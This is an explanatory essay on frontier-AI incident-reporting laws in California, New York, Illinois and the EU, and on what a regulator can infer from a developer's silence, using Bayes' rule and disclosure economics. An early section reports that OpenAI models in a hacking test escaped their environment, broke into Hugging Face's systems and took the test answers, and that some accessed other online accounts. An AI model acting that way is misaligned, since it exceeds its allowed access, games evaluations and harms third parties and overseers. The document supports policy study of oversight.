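# What an absence of incident reports from a frontier AI developer does and does not show

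## What must frontier developers report, and what is silence evidence about?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to tell a government body when something goes seriously wrong with a model. Here, a *report* is a filing to a regulator under one of these laws, and a *public disclosure* is an announcement to the public. *Silence* is a period in which a developer with a legal duty to report incidents files no incident report. Each of these laws will produce periods of silence. During such a period, the developer may have had no incident, or it may have missed one, decided that it did not count, or kept quiet about it. The regulator has to judge how likely each explanation is.

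An incident in July 2026 showed how far apart a report and a public disclosure can be. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that it had caught and contained an attack on its systems by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. Several of its models, including an unreleased research prototype, had been taking an internal test of hacking ability without some of the usual safeguards. They got out of the test environment and onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took the answers to the test. OpenAI wrote that its security team had noticed the anomalous activity. By the time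 the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and started to reconstruct what had happened.

A week after its first statement, OpenAI said its ongoing review had found a small number of other cases in which models got into individual accounts on other online services. Some happened during this incident and a few during other tests.

OpenAI itself disclosed all of this publicly, after Hugging Face had announced the breach. That disclosure does not settle whether the law required a report. Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold in California's law. On that view, OpenAI could lawfully have filed no report in California about an event it publicly called unprecedented.

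### The reporting laws

California's law is the oldest of the three state laws and the model for the other two. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. The duty to report falls on every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. What they must report is a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

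1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to draw out such behavior, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

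"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count toward the $1 billion.

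The first three kinds of incident all require harm that has already occurred, and two of them require a death or injury. Only the fourth can apply when no harm has occurred, and its two conditions narrow it a good deal. Developers must therefore report a small class of very bad events and one class of warning sign under SB 53.

The developer has 15 days from when it "discovers" an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell whichever authority is appropriate. That may be the police, so the Office of Emergency Services may not be the first to hear of the most urgent incidents.

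An incident that nobody at the company has noticed creates no deadline, and the reporting clause sets no standard for how hard the company must look. Elsewhere, the law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A large developer therefore has some duty to look for incidents, but it writes the standard for that search itself.

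A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but this penalty clause does not apply to it.

New York and Illinois built on the same design, with New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding independent audits. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that the three laws share scope and definitions and appear to have been deliberately coordinated. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the Washington think tank AEI, also groups them together. It defends mandated transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than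 prescriptive rules can follow. That defense depends on developers disclosing the information, so silence is an awkward case for this kind of law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it to match California's wording (CalMatters, 2025). The March 2026 amendments kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP. The governor's office put that deadline at 72 hours when she signed the bill. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) gives the start date as January 1, 2027.

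The Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, takes effect on the same day. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Illinois Senate Democrats say it requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Carahsoft, a software vendor, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and says the first annual audits are in 2028.

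The European Union's AI Act uses a different definition. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to keep track of, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A serious incident can be a single death or serious harm to one person's health, with no 50-person minimum. It can also be serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to "keep track of" incidents also implies looking for them, which a duty to report what a company "discovers" does not.

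The Act does not define "undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign as a way to show compliance, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

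| Law | In force from | Deadline for a report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any appropriate authority |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | State oversight office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours from learning of the incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for the 24-hour notice, law enforcement or a public safety authority |
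| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2, 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office |

From January 2027, a developer that finds an incident covered by both laws may have to report it to Illinois within three days but to California only within fifteen. Illinois could therefore have a report for up to twelve days before California receives one, even if the developer fully complies with both laws.

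A second lawful reason for silence is that a developer is following a federal standard instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how all three state laws let developers meet some duties this way. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent, even if the rule doesn't require any reports to California. New York's law likewise doesn't require the federal standard to include reports to the state, according to the section-by-section summary in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In California, a developer must first declare to the Office that it intends to follow the federal rule, so the regulator would know why it received no reports.

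### Who sees silence

A regulator may have received incident reports that the public never hears about. SB 53 exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot request them. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. CalMatters notes that even these recipients may get redacted copies, because companies can claim trade secrets. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* introduces the state's portal, which takes confidential submissions from both developers and members of the public.

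No official count of the reports California has received appears to be public as of early December 2026. The number could be zero or thirty. Outsiders can't conclude from the lack of news about reports that all is probably well, because a report would not have made the news either.

Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Readers will learn something about the industry as a whole but very little about any one company. If the report shows no incidents, they will know that no developer filed a report, or at least that the Office reviewed none. If it shows four, they will not know whether four companies filed one report each or one company filed all four, or which developers filed none.

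Reporting is no more open in Europe, where the AI Act's general duty of confidentiality covers what the AI Office receives from developers. American states also don't necessarily see the reports that other states receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share these reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

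So only the regulator that should have received a developer's report can see that the developer has filed nothing. In California, the state may still have other information about a developer that has filed no incident report. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Members of the public can also report incidents, and SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks when they take serious concerns to the attorney general.

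*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. According to the study, the state will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents. Eight days after its publication, the governor's office published recommendations that would, among many other changes, expand incident reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The recommendations are proposals, and the definitions in SB 53 stand until the legislature changes them.

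### Four steps from event to report

For a report to exist, four things have to happen in order:

1. The incident happens.
2. The developer finds it.
3. The developer judges it reportable.
4. The developer files.

Silence can arise at any of the four, and the regulator cannot tell which. If it arises at the first, no incident took place, which is good news, but at any of the other three, an incident took place and the regulator does not know about it.

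Incidents are hard to find when the actor is software that works quickly inside the company's own network. OpenAI's later updates are a small example. The company found the cases involving other services because it was already searching its records after a large breach. State AI laws offer limited help. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that they require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the companies must keep. A company that keeps sparse logs will discover fewer incidents, and if the law only requires it to report incidents it "discovers", it will have to file fewer reports.

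The developer must next judge whether the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and California's reporting form must include the reasons it does. The person who fills in the form has to argue that the company's own model caused a reportable harm, or that the model deceived the company in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about what "materially" means. A developer that decides that an incident does not qualify has nothing to file, and SB 53 does not require it to report that decision to the state.

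The developer must then submit the report. At this stage it knows of the incident and accepts that it counts, so a missing report is a clear violation once the deadline has passed. California law allows a developer to stay silent for the first two weeks after discovering an incident.

The last three steps combine into the *reporting probability*, r, which is the chance that an incident, if it happened, would have reached the regulator as a report by now. It is the chance that the developer finds the incident, times the chance that it judges a found incident reportable, times the chance that it has by now filed a report on an incident it judged reportable. If each of the three chances is 90%, r is only about 73%. For r to reach 90%, the three have to average a little under 97%.

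The value of r also depends on how long ago the incident happened. Under a 15-day deadline, r is close to zero for an incident that happened yesterday, even if the developer is honest. It rises as the deadline passes and slow investigations finish, so a lack of reports about March is stronger evidence in June than on April 1.

### Bayes' rule for silence

Bayes' rule is the standard tool for working out how much silence should change a regulator's estimate that an incident occurred. It takes the probability of a claim before new evidence, called the *prior*, and gives the probability after it, called the *posterior*. Here the claim is that a particular developer had a reportable incident in a particular period, the evidence is silence, and the prior is p.

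Suppose for the moment that there are no false reports, meaning that a developer with no reportable incident never files one. Then silence can come about in two ways. There was an incident and it failed to reach the regulator, which has probability p(1 − r). Or there was no incident, which has probability 1 − p, and silence was then certain. The posterior is the first of these as a share of the two together:

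posterior = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

In words: of all the ways the regulator could have ended up hearing nothing, take the fraction in which there was something to hear.

Suppose a regulator starts with a prior of 30% and believes that r is 0.9. The numerator is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the denominator is 0.03 + 0.7 = 0.73. The posterior is 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%.

Among 1,000 developers in that position, 300 would have an incident, and 270 of those incidents would be reported. The regulator would hear nothing from the other 30 developers or from the 700 that had no incident, so 30 of the 730 silent developers would have had an incident. Silence therefore lowers the estimated chance of an incident from 30% to about 4%, mostly because we assumed that r is 0.9. Nobody can check that assumption against California's record, because the state has published no figures.

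A shorter form of the formula multiplies the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Silence has probability 1 − r if there was an incident and 1 if there was not, so its likelihood ratio is 1 − r, or 0.1 in the example. Prior odds of 3 to 7 become 0.3 to 7, which is again about 4%. If r is 1, silence proves that there was no incident, and if r is 0, silence leaves the prior unchanged. The public in California is close to the second case, because it would not see a report even if one existed.

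How silence affects p depends on which claim p refers to. It could be the chance that OpenAI had a reportable incident in July, or the chance that OpenAI's models did something seriously wrong that month. For the first claim, r covers the chance that the developer finds the incident, judges it reportable and files a report. For the second, r must also cover the chance that a serious event fits the legal definition at all, so it can only be lower. If California read its own law correctly, r for the Hugging Face break-in was close to zero there, barring a voluntary filing, and a regulator with no other source of news would have been right to leave its estimate of such break-ins unchanged. The 4% in the worked case is the chance of a reportable incident, so a regulator would be wrong to treat it as the chance of any serious trouble.

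The assumption of no false reports may not hold, because a cautious developer might file on a borderline event that turns out not to qualify. If developers with no reportable incident file with probability f, the likelihood ratio of silence becomes (1 − r) / (1 − f). With r at 0.9, raising f from zero to 0.05 barely changes the ratio, from 0.1 to about 0.105. If f were larger than r, silence would be more common among developers with an incident than among those without one, so it would raise the regulator's estimate of the probability of an incident. When f is zero, the ratio is 1 − r, which is never above one, so silence can lower that estimate or leave it unchanged but cannot raise it.

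## Why would anyone read silence as an admission?

Economists who study disclosure often treat a firm's silence as evidence against it. In their standard model, a seller knows how good its product is and could prove it for free, so silence implies that the seller has nothing good to show. This happens through *unraveling*, in which every seller with provable good news discloses it, until only the worst have reason to stay silent.

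The idea grew out of a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970, using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") offer a price that suits an average car, so owners of good cars keep them. In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, Viscusi (1978) considered what happens if sellers with above-average quality can get a certificate instead of leaving the market. In Viscusi's labor market examples, certification "unravels from the top down". Those with the highest quality seek it first, which lowers the average among the rest and gives the next best a reason to follow.

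Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, then showed that this process can continue until buyers take silence to mean the worst possible quality, even when there is only one seller.

### Five firms of provable quality

Suppose five firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five qualities but not which firm has which, and they pay a price equal to their best estimate of a product's quality. No law requires firms to disclose their quality.

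If all five firms stay silent, buyers' best estimate of each one's value is the average, 3. Firms 4 and 5 are worth more than that, so they disclose. Buyers then know that the silent firms are 1, 2 and 3, and lower their estimate to 2. Firm 3 now has a reason to disclose as well, because it is worth more than the new estimate.

| Silent firms | How buyers read silence | Who then discloses |
|---|---|---|
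| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody has anything to gain |

The process can't stop earlier, because the best firm in any group of unequal quality is above the group's average, so it always gains by disclosing. Whether or not Firm 1 discloses, it gets a price of 1 and buyers can tell its quality.

The same reasoning holds on a finer scale. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) gives an example with films whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If studios hide every film below 50 from critics, moviegoers expect a hidden film to be a 25, so studios do better to show critics every film above 25. Moviegoers then expect a hidden film to be a 12.5, and so on down to zero.

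A buyer can work through the rounds in advance, without waiting for them to happen in the market. Grossman assumes that the buyer has never dealt with the seller and never will again, which gives the seller the best possible chance to mislead. A seller offers a closed box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or make any true statement about the number. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. In general, the buyer assumes the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, so the seller does best to tell the whole truth.

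Milgrom set up the same argument as a "game of persuasion" and meant it to apply to regulation, among other things. The informed party may be a salesman or a regulated firm, and the party that decides may be a buyer or a regulator. The salesman holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any. One possible outcome is that the buyer ignores everything and the salesman, knowing this, says nothing useful. Milgrom sets that outcome aside because it requires the buyer to disregard precise and relevant evidence. In every other outcome, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything relevant to the decision.

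### What the argument assumes

Unraveling depends on five conditions.

1. Disclosure is free. Stating the weight of a diamond costs almost nothing. A doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers, in another of Grossman's examples, might first have to give the patient four years of medical training.
2. Anyone can check what the seller discloses. A buyer can count the oranges in a box, but can't check a doctor's claim to be the best in the world.
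3. Buyers know that the seller has the information. The buyer of apples knows that the seller has counted them.
4. Everyone agrees on what counts as better. Every buyer prefers more apples, and the seller knows it.
5. Buyers are skeptical, and the seller expects them to be.

Firms of middling quality may not disclose if doing so has a cost, and a firm may also be silent because it lacks the information. Economists have modeled these cases separately. They have also disagreed about how good the proof must be. De and Nabar argued in 1991 that unraveling fails when certification is imperfect. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* replies that full separation of good from bad is still possible once the model includes the buyer's decision whether to buy.

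Some buyers may be skeptical of silence while others are not. In the five-firm example, suppose that 60% of buyers draw no conclusion from silence and value any silent firm at 3. The other 40% work out which firms are silent, and the price is the average of what all buyers would pay. If firms 1 and 2 are silent, each sells for 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4. Firm 3 still does better by disclosing, but firm 2 doesn't, so unraveling stops one step short and both silent firms get more than they are worth. If fewer than a third of buyers were naive, firm 2 would disclose. A market with some naive buyers can therefore still look fully disclosed, although firm 1 would keep profiting from them.

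Grossman set out to test the common claim that sellers mislead buyers by withholding information they could easily disclose, and that a disclosure law is needed to stop them. In his model, when all five conditions hold, buyers' suspicion is enough to make sellers disclose, so a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

### Bad news reverses the argument

The label on a box of apples can prove that the box holds at least six, which raises the buyer's estimate. A developer can prove that it had at least one incident by describing one, but no description of an incident can prove that there were no others, so a report can only prove something that makes the developer look worse.

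Suppose five developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents last year. Reporting is voluntary, nobody will ever discover a hidden incident, and each developer wants the regulator's estimate of its incidents to be as low as possible. With no reports, the regulator expects two incidents from each. The developer with none would like to distinguish itself, but it has nothing to file. If the developer with four filed one report, the regulator would know it had between 1 and 4 incidents and would expect at least 2.5. Each further report would raise the estimate again. So nobody files, and the estimate stays at two for all five.

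In this case r is zero and silence carries no information, because every developer would have been silent whatever had happened. As in Akerlof's used-car market without certificates, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad, a developer with a clean record is judged no better than one with four incidents.

Real developers may also disclose an incident to warn the rest of the industry, or because they expect the news to come out anyway. By the time OpenAI spoke about the July breach, for example, keeping quiet carried some risk of exposure. But a regulator that relied on such motives would hear mostly about incidents that someone else could already see.

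A law against lying doesn't help here either, because a developer that hides an incident and files nothing has made no false statement. Such a law is enough in the apple example because a seller with a full box wants to say it is full, and the law makes that statement credible.

Milgrom noted that the model assumes the buyer can verify both the salesman's data and the claim "I have reported everything I know". Incident reporting breaks this assumption, because a developer with no incidents has that claim as its only good news and no easy way to prove it.

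#### An enforced duty to report

When the law requires developers to report incidents and penalizes those that don't, a developer with an incident will file if it expects hiding the incident to be worse for it than reporting it. A developer with no incident still has nothing to file. Because the two now behave differently, a regulator can treat silence as evidence in the developer's favor, whereas the apple seller's silence counts against the seller.

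If every developer found every incident, judged it correctly and filed on time, r would be 1, and silence after the deadline would prove that no reportable incident had occurred. Like the empty apple box, this is an extreme case. The regulator can treat silence as proof of a clean record only if detection and compliance are perfect, just as a buyer can treat it as proof of the worst quality only if good sellers could freely have proved their quality. The four reporting laws create neither situation, because they require developers to report bad news and can't guarantee that developers find it or file it.

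Milgrom defines news as good if it improves the reader's estimate whatever the reader believed before, short of certainty, and neutral if it leaves every such belief unchanged. For a system with an unknown failure rate, Milgrom notes, a period without failure is good news. But a regulator observes only that there were no reports. If a developer has an incident in that period with probability x, and an incident is reported with probability r, the probability of silence is 1 − rx, again assuming no false reports. If r is zero, every developer is silent, so silence is neutral. If r is positive and the same for all developers, a safer developer is more likely to be silent, so silence is good news about a developer's safety.

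But r, the probability that an incident is reported if it occurs, may well differ between developers. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of an incident and an r of 0.9, while a careless one has a 40% chance and an r of 0.2, perhaps because it hardly looks for incidents. The careful developer is then silent with probability 0.91 and the careless one with probability 0.92. Silence is therefore almost no help in telling them apart, and is slightly more likely from the careless one. If the regulator initially thought the two kinds equally likely, silence would lower its estimate of the probability that an incident occurred only from 25% to about 18%.

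#### A provable clean record

The other solution is to let developers prove that they had few incidents. Suppose an auditor could establish a developer's exact number of incidents for free. The developers with zero and one would ask for an audit, since both are below the average of two. The remaining three developers would average three incidents, so the developer with two would also want an audit, and then so would the developer with three. The regulator could conclude that the only developer to refuse had four.

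In that world, the admission is refusing an audit, which is different from failing to file reports. The audit would also have to be voluntary. If the law requires audits of every developer, as Illinois will each year for large ones, there is no refusal to interpret, and the regulator has to rely on what the auditor finds. No real audit is free or certain to find every incident, so a developer could also have innocent reasons for refusing one.

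Grossman's second model, for sellers who can't prove their quality, is closer to how a penalty works. A used-car dealer can't easily prove how the last owner drove, but both sides can see whether the car breaks down. The dealer can therefore offer a warranty, and buyers will read anything less than a full one as a sign of trouble. A fine for an unreported incident resembles a warranty that the law imposes on the developer, who pays if the incident is discovered. But a hidden incident may never be discovered, whereas a buyer always notices a car that won't start.

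The original argument does apply to some of what AI developers know. The result of a safety test can be good news, and a developer can publish it in enough detail for others to check. A reader who knows that a developer ran a test but can't find the result can reasonably be suspicious. Milgrom also describes a version where the buyer has time for only a few of the salesman's pieces of data. The salesman presents the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. California's regulator could read the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments that large developers send it in roughly the same way, provided it knows how many assessments a developer made.

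### Do readers draw the inference?

Even when good news is easy to share and prove, unraveling requires readers to reason several steps ahead. Economists have looked for unraveling in supermarkets, restaurants, cinemas and laboratories, and have mostly found it incomplete.

The closest match to the theory comes from a study of salad dressings. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) used nutrition labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the United States made the labels compulsory on most foods. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most higher-fat dressings did not, so the upper part of the market had unraveled as the theory predicted.

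Mathios found that fat content varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, and that sales of the fattiest fell significantly when the law required them all to carry labels. This suggests that shoppers had not assumed the worst about unlabeled bottles, since they would then have learned nothing worse from the labels. It doesn't prove that they were naive, because someone who had correctly guessed the *average* fat content of unlabeled dressings would also have been unpleasantly surprised by the fattiest.

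Top-graded restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, also depart from the theory. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied the A-to-D hygiene grades that the county adopted in 2011. Inspectors still visited every kitchen, but each restaurant could choose whether to make its grade public. If it declined, the county still posted the inspection details online without the grade, according to a summary from the American Economic Association. Disclosure therefore took little effort, and the county itself vouched for the grade.

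Only 58% of inspections under the new system led to an online grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, as the theory predicts, but Bederson and colleagues found that the better A restaurants disclosed less often than the weaker A restaurants. They think the best explanation is a mixture of signaling and "countersignaling", in which a middling firm shows its credentials to avoid being mistaken for a bad one, while an excellent firm doesn't because it expects people to recognize its quality anyway. *False Modesty* develops this idea by examining what happens if people treat boasting about good news as bad news. A reader who took every missing grade as an admission of poor results would have been wrong about some of the cleanest restaurants in the county. A regulator that offered AI developers a voluntary audit could make the same mistake about a well-regarded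 company that turned it down.

Both of those studies look mainly at what sellers do. Films provide better evidence about the people interpreting the silence. Studios normally show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they withhold it, which the industry calls a cold opening. Brown and colleagues studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009, including 163 that studios had withheld. On a scale from 0 to 100 based on the critics' eventual ratings, the withheld films ranked about 32 points lower on average. A moviegoer who noticed that a film had no reviews on opening day had good reason to expect a poor film.

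They then compared box-office revenue for withheld and reviewed films, adjusting for ratings, production budget, advertising, number of theaters, the fame of the stars and other factors. If moviegoers drew the right inference, withholding a film should not affect its revenue once its quality is accounted for. But withheld films earned about 6% more on their opening weekend in 2000–2005, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and about 35% more in 2006–2009. Audiences also rated the withheld films lower than the critics' scores predicted, which suggests that they had expected something better. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, put the premium at 10–30% across 1,303 films and also found that fans were disappointed.

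Neither paper shows that withholding a film caused the extra revenue, because studios choose which films to withhold and may choose the ones that critics would hurt most. An acclaimed drama would probably not earn more if its studio withheld it from reviewers. Brown and colleagues nevertheless find that a model with limited reasoning fits the data better than one with fully rational moviegoers. In that model, the least strategic moviegoers think studios withhold films at random, so they expect a withheld film to be average. A studio that understands this withholds anything worse than average. The share of withheld films rose from about 6% in the first six years to about 18% in the last four, and studios may have been learning how little audiences inferred from a missing review.

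A laboratory experiment can remove the selection problem because the experimenter controls what each participant knows. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a simple game. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted. The researchers also asked the players what they believed. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Senders who expected receivers to be more credulous withheld more, and senders' expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

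The experiment involved no reputations, advertising budgets or critics, which makes ordinary naivety a more plausible explanation for the film results. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

### From consumers to an expert regulator

A regulator has advantages over someone choosing a film, because it can read filings carefully, ask follow-up questions and employ people who know the theory. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) finds that a decision maker may be able to get the truth from a single interested party that can provide verifiable information. The decision maker must be strategically sophisticated and know both the relevant variables and what that party wants. Otherwise, even competition among several interested parties isn't generally sufficient.

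An AI regulator can be sophisticated, and it can safely assume that a developer would rather look safe than dangerous. Being well informed about the relevant variables is much harder, because the regulator would need some idea of what the developer's monitoring could have detected and what kinds of failure its newest models are capable of, and the developer may be the only one who knows. A developer with a clean record also has no verifiable good news to disclose, and a more sophisticated regulator wouldn't change that.

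Receivers in the laboratory needed repeated feedback, and experts may need it too. Someone who sees an unreviewed film finds out within two hours whether that was a mistake, but a regulator that wrongly trusts a developer's silence may not find out for years, if ever. It could see a hundred quarters pass without a report and learn nothing about how often silence was misleading unless it investigated some of them. So I expect experience alone to do little to improve a regulator's judgment.

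The consumers in these studies thought too well of those who kept quiet. Moviegoers, for example, read nothing into a missing review, though it was a warning. A regulator that takes a lack of reports as proof that no incident occurred makes the same kind of mistake. It ignores why there were no reports, and their absence is only weak reassurance.

A regulator that relied too heavily on the apple-box argument could treat every silent developer as guilty. Developers with nothing to report could escape that suspicion only by filing something, so they would start to report trivial events. The false-report rate f would rise, and the regulator would have more filings to read and less reason to infer anything from a developer's silence.

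A regulator has better grounds for suspicion when it already knows from an employee, a victim or another company that an event took place. If the developer still hasn't filed a report after the deadline, the explanation can't be that nothing happened, although the developer may have missed the event or lawfully decided that it didn't qualify.

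## What happens when reporting costs more than staying silent?

Unraveling depends on disclosure being free. Boyan Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) keep the assumption that the seller knows its own quality and can't lie about it, but add a fixed cost of disclosing. The seller may have to pay for a certificate, for example, or the information may help a competitor (accounting researchers call this a proprietary cost). In both models, some sellers stay silent because disclosing would cost them more than they would gain.

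### Where unraveling stops

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, buyers pay their best estimate of it, and disclosing costs c. If every seller with quality below x stays silent, the silent products average x/2, so each sells for that price. A seller with quality x could instead disclose, sell for x and keep x − c. The disclosure threshold is the quality at which both choices pay the same:

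x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c.

If the disclosure cost c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, so the lowest 40% of sellers stay silent and get 0.2 each. A seller with quality 0.41 discloses and keeps 0.21, while one with quality 0.39 would keep only 0.19 and so stays silent.

Unraveling still starts with the best sellers, as it did with the five firms. When everyone is silent, the price is 0.5, and only sellers above 0.7 gain by disclosing. Once they disclose, the price of a silent product falls to 0.35 and sellers above 0.55 follow, then those above 0.475. Each round adds fewer sellers, and the cutoff never falls below 0.4. If disclosure were free, the cutoff would fall to zero. If c were 0.5 or more, even the best seller would stay silent, and buyers could infer nothing from silence.

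When c is 0.2, silence still lowers a buyer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.2, but it no longer singles out the worst sellers. A buyer who assumed silence meant the worst possible quality would pay nothing for products worth 0.2 on average, some of them worth almost 0.4.

Richarson (2001) summarizes two of Verrecchia's results in a note also titled *Discretionary Disclosure*. The threshold for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosing, and it falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more.

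Jovanovic also concluded that sellers in such a market disclose more than is good for society. In the example, the average price is 0.5 whether or not sellers disclose, but with disclosure 60% of them each spend 0.2 on proof, so sellers keep only 0.38 on average. The spending only moves money from worse sellers to better ones. Incident reports are different because other people can use them. For example, a regulator that learns how a model escaped its test environment can warn every other developer. The developer that files the report bears the burden and gets little of that benefit, so developers that consider only their own interests will probably file too few reports.

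### The decision to file or conceal

A developer's reason to report an incident is to avoid the consequences of hiding it. Suppose the developer weighs only costs. Filing costs C, which includes lawyers, staff time, the investigation that may follow and any delay to a product. Concealment costs nothing unless someone exposes it, which happens with probability q. The developer then pays a fine F and suffers other losses L, such as lawsuits, canceled contracts and a regulator that no longer believes it. It files if

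C < q(F + L).

Suppose a report costs a developer $5 million to file, concealment has a 20% chance of being exposed, and the fine is $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows per violation. The $5 million is only an illustration, since no developer has published what a report costs it. The developer files if 5 < 0.2 × (1 + L), where L is its other losses from exposure in millions of dollars, so those losses must exceed $24 million. The fine adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of concealment. Even if exposure were certain, the fine alone would be cheaper than filing, so the other losses have to provide most of the deterrent.

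The table shows how large those other losses must be, in millions of dollars, for different filing costs and chances of exposure. The fine is $1 million throughout.

| Cost of filing | 10% chance of exposure | 20% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 4 | 1.5 | The fine alone is enough |
| $5 million | 49 | 24 | 4.6 |
| $50 million | 499 | 249 | 54.6 |

L includes costs that the developer would also have faced if it had filed a report. If someone exposes a hidden incident, the developer still has to pay for lawyers and an investigation. If these cost the same $5 million, only the other $19 million of the $24 million has to come from the concealment itself, for instance because a judge or customer treats a company that hid an incident more harshly than one that reported it. If courts and customers punish only the incident, a developer with a low chance of exposure is better off hiding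 it.

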